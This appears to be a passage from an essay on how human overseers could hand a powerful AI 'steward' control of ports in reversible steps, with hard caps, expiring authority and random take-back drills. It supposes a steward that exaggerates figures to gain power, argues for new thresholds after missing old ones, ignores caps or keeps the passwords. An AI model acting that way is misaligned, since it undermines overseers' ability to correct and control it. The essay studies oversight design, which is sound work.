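The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most forceful version of this case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He points out that about 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligent AI could raise people's average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it immediately would lengthen the expected lives of people now alive, compared with never launching it, as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400). When Bostrom allows for safety work that lowers the risk over time, the best delay is usually less than ten years. If safety progress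 is very slow, an earlier launch can be better because waiting gains little.

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today and acknowledges that also counting future generations could justify very long delays. The 97% figure compares only years of life, so a world where people lived for centuries under a government they could never change would count as a success. Overseers should still include preventable deaths in the harm from delay. If those deaths raised the harm from delay at the ports from 2 units to 5, delay would be better only if the risk were above 10%, which would require giving the steward's estimate less than 10% of the weight. The overseers would also need an independent estimate of these deaths, since a steward seeking more power could exaggerate them.

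### Expanding a steward's powers in steps

Overseers can lose less by waiting if they hand over control a little at a time. Joshua Gans argues that people can assess some harms of AI only by using it in real markets, so slowing it down may also slow learning (his study is summarized in Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*). His argument is weaker when people can't reverse what they have done. Small, reversible steps offer some of the same learning at less risk. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) similarly finds that when society can learn about a technology's risks over time, the best path of adoption is gradual and typically starts slowly before speeding up.

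The steward might run two of the twenty ports for a year, then four, then eight. Its authority over each port would expire unless the overseers renewed it, so control would return to people by default. Before each step, the overseers would publish the results that would stop the expansion, such as people needing more than 48 hours to get any port working without the steward. The steward could still explain a bad result, but its explanation could affect only the rules for later steps. This prevents it from arguing for a new threshold after missing the old one.

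*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) gives a mathematical argument for such limits. In its model, a developer privately learns whether a technology is harmful while developing it, and the regulator doesn't know what the developer might learn. The developer is also willing to take more risk than the regulator. The danger is that, as long as no disaster happens, the developer becomes just confident enough to continue, although the regulator would stop if it held the same belief. For instance, if the chance of harm is 6%, a developer that accepts up to 10% would continue, while a regulator that accepts only 2% would stop.

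Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a fixed fee combined with a hard limit on development gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee. Below the limit, further development carries no extra charge, so the developer can respond freely to what it learns. If it becomes pessimistic enough to stop, the more cautious regulator would want it to stop too. At the limit, the developer must stop however optimistic it is. Without a hard limit, the regulator's worst-case losses can be unbounded under some assumptions about its aversion to risk.

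For a steward, the equivalent would be a cap on how many functions it controls. The theory assumes that the developer obeys the limit, but overseers could not count on that from a steward strong enough to ignore it. The theory also optimizes for the worst case, so a cap may block some expansions that would have gone well.

Fixed thresholds can become outdated, as the American housing regulator's stress test did when mortgage lending changed. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose letting the limit move, but only in response to changes in the regulator's own beliefs. This is harder to apply to a steward, because much of what the overseers believe may come from the steward. Before loosening a threshold, the overseers could require evidence collected by their own staff. They could also review thresholds on set dates rather than after a bad reading. They could still tighten a threshold at any time, since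 a mistaken tightening is usually easier to reverse.

### Testing whether people can take a function back

Expanding the steward's control step by step is safe only if the steps can be reversed, and the steward may understand whether they can better than its overseers do. The claim that people could take back the ports is a causal claim about what would happen if they tried. But overseers can test it by taking a port back, which is a more direct test than they have for a forecast of collapse in forty years.

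The overseers could use the kind of drill described earlier, choosing the port and the week at random. The drill should test authority as well as skill, because staff who can work every crane still can't run the port if the steward holds the passwords or if shipping companies accept instructions only from the steward. The overseers would record how long the port took to recover and how much cargo it handled. These tests would cost money and delay some ships, but a failure at one port would cost much less than the same failure at all twenty.

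A few successes would not prove much. If people pass ten independent tests in a row, the true chance of failure could still be as high as 26%, by the usual 95% confidence limit. After thirty in a row, the limit is still almost 10%.

Testing ports one at a time can also miss problems that arise when people need to take them all back at once. Suppose each port passes its test by borrowing engineers from ports that people still run. Each handover looks reversible, but once the steward runs all twenty ports, no human-run ports are left to lend engineers. A steward with a good model of the labour market might see this long before the overseers do. Its warning would deserve more trust here than its assurance that a handover was reversible.

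Overseers could therefore treat a step as irreversible until people had reversed a similar one under realistic conditions. They could test several ports together and forbid them to borrow from the rest. They would also have to repeat the tests, because people who can take back a port this year may be unable to in ten years, after its last experienced crane operators have retired.
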